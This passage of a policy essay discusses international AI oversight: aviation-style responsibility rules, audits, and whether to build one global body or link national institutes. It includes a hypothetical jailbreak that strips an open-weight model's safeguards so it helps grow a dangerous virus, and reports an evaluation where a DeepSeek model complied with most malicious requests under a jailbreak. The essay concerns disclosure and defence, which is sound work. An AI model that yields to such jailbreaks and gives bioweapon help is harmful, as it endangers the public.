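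The technical panels also exist in early form, since the network's members already draft guidance together. A council that adopts standards would be harder to create, because it would need both the United States and China as members, and its voting rule would have to prevent either from blocking every change without causing either to leave. The timetable would also have to be shorter, though even with a one-month comment period and a default application date three months after adoption, a standard would still be one generation of models behind.

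Aviation assigns each aircraft type a "state of design", normally the country whose authority certified the design. That country must send its safety orders to every country where the aircraft is registered, and those countries report faults back to it. For a model that a company runs on its own servers, the equivalent is the developer's home country. Responsibility is less clear when a French company adapts a model from Chinese weights and a hospital in Kenya installs it. A workable rule might make the original developer's country responsible for faults in the original weights and the adapter's country responsible for the adapter's changes.

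Countries need a reason to comply. Macron has argued that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the Paris Call's principles. Aviation uses the same incentive, which works because aircraft have to land in the countries they serve. It would also work for companies that sell access to models they host, but it gives much less leverage over downloadable models, because anyone can copy published weights across borders without approval.

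ICAO audits how well governments supervise aviation and does not inspect each airline. A similar audit for AI could check whether a country's institute has access to models, enough staff and a working address for reports. This could avoid one political obstacle, because the country would not be asked to open its laboratories to foreigners.

### A dangerous weakness in a rival's model

Suppose the American centre finds that one short prompt removes the safeguards from a Chinese company's model, which then gives accurate help with growing a dangerous virus. Nobody has misused the model in this way yet, and the company has published the weights.

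The centre should tell the developer first, as software researchers routinely do across borders. The developer will want proof, but the transcripts contain the dangerous advice. Canada's safety institute has argued, in a post that UK AISI summarised, for being open about an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding sensitive details such as jailbreaks. In this case the centre should send the developer the jailbreak privately but withhold the model's answers. The company's engineers can then reproduce the fault themselves, without anyone sending instructions for a virus to another country.

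A repair will protect people who use the company's own service or download the next version, but it won't fix existing copies. The warning therefore also has to reach people who can limit the harm in other ways, such as companies that make DNA to order, which could screen orders more strictly.

It is unclear whether the finding belongs in the US-China channel, because the channel is for incidents and no incident has occurred yet. The escalation criteria that Gomez and colleagues tested also start from an event. The two governments could add confirmed findings of this sort as a separate category when they write their protocols.

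Beijing may not trust test results from the American centre. In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as evidence of American superiority and a reason not to rely on foreign AI. The measurements may have been sound, but a Chinese official had good reason to see them as advertising. A third institute could repeat the test before either government comments. Singapore's is a good candidate because it helped lead the network's joint exercises, and it could repeat the test accurately because the network records every setting.

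The centre may also never send the warning, because an intelligence agency would rather use the weakness. The US National Security Agency reportedly exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years, and told the company only after somebody had stolen the agency's tool for exploiting it. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack used that flaw to lock more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including some in British hospitals. A law could require the centre to notify the developer within, say, 14 days unless a named minister signs a refusal, which would at least make the minister answerable for the delay.

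A government can also protect its own people without waiting for a rival to agree. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX 8 on 11 March 2019, two days before the United States did. The two countries were in a trade war, and some commentators suspected a political motive, but dozens of other regulators soon made the same decision. A restriction on an AI system is harder to dismiss as protectionism if several institutes have independently confirmed the weakness behind it.

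### A single body or linked national ones

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a call for stronger control of frontier models on 21 September 2026. They asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds. The first 22 signatories included the leaders of Australia, Canada and Germany, but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). By late November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed, Head Topics reported.

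The best argument for a single body is that rival countries could accept a neutral tester's findings even where they would reject each other's. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have worked in countries that would never admit American officials. A universal body would also hear from countries like Barbados. According to Guterres, 111 of the countries at the Global Dialogue in July had never taken part in an international discussion of AI.

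The most serious objection to an international AI agency is that the countries with the models can refuse to cooperate. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Without the United States and China, the agency would write standards for models it could not examine. The IAEA has a similar weakness, because the five recognised nuclear powers accept its inspections only at sites they choose to offer. An AI agency with the same arrangement could end up inspecting every country except those with the most dangerous systems.

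Linked national bodies could start sooner, because the institutes already have staff and agreements with developers. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, proposes that the network host rapid-response teams of technical experts, beginning with allies that already share intelligence. It considers consensus-based forums too slow for an emergency but useful beforehand for settling terms and limits. Britain and Canada are already moving this way. Their renewed partnership provides for sharing sensitive reports through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand, and for possible staff exchanges (The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026)).

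This approach connects countries that already trust one another, but the most dangerous gaps lie between those that don't. It also leaves out nearly every poor country. Members can share only what their governments allow. When US officials told the American centre in June to stop publishing its assessments, other countries lost one of their best sources on American models. Countries can at least add links gradually. Inviting a Chinese institute to a joint test on fraud or language would reveal few secrets and give the two sides' engineers a working relationship before they need one.

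Guterres took a position between the two at the Barbados summit. He called on governments to draw up, within a year, a common framework for managing AI risk that includes every country and has independent oversight (Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). According to UA.News, the framework would include common safety measures, coordinated testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of frontier models. Gill said it would not be a treaty or a regulation, and WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reported that Guterres did not assume one model would suit every country. The plan is therefore closer to linked national bodies, although he has also welcomed exploring a new institution.

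Guterres leaves office on 31 December, so his successor inherits the deadline, which falls in the same month as the G20 summit where Burnham hopes to settle his Manchester Compact. The G20 is the better place to agree on what each country must report and to whom, because it includes both the United States and China. The UN is better placed to extend testing and warnings to countries outside that group. A year is enough to negotiate a short agreement on notification, judging by the five months it took after Chernobyl, but that negotiation had the urgency of a recent reactor explosion. Detailed technical standards would take longer, since ICAO usually needs about two years even with its panels, council and staff already in place.
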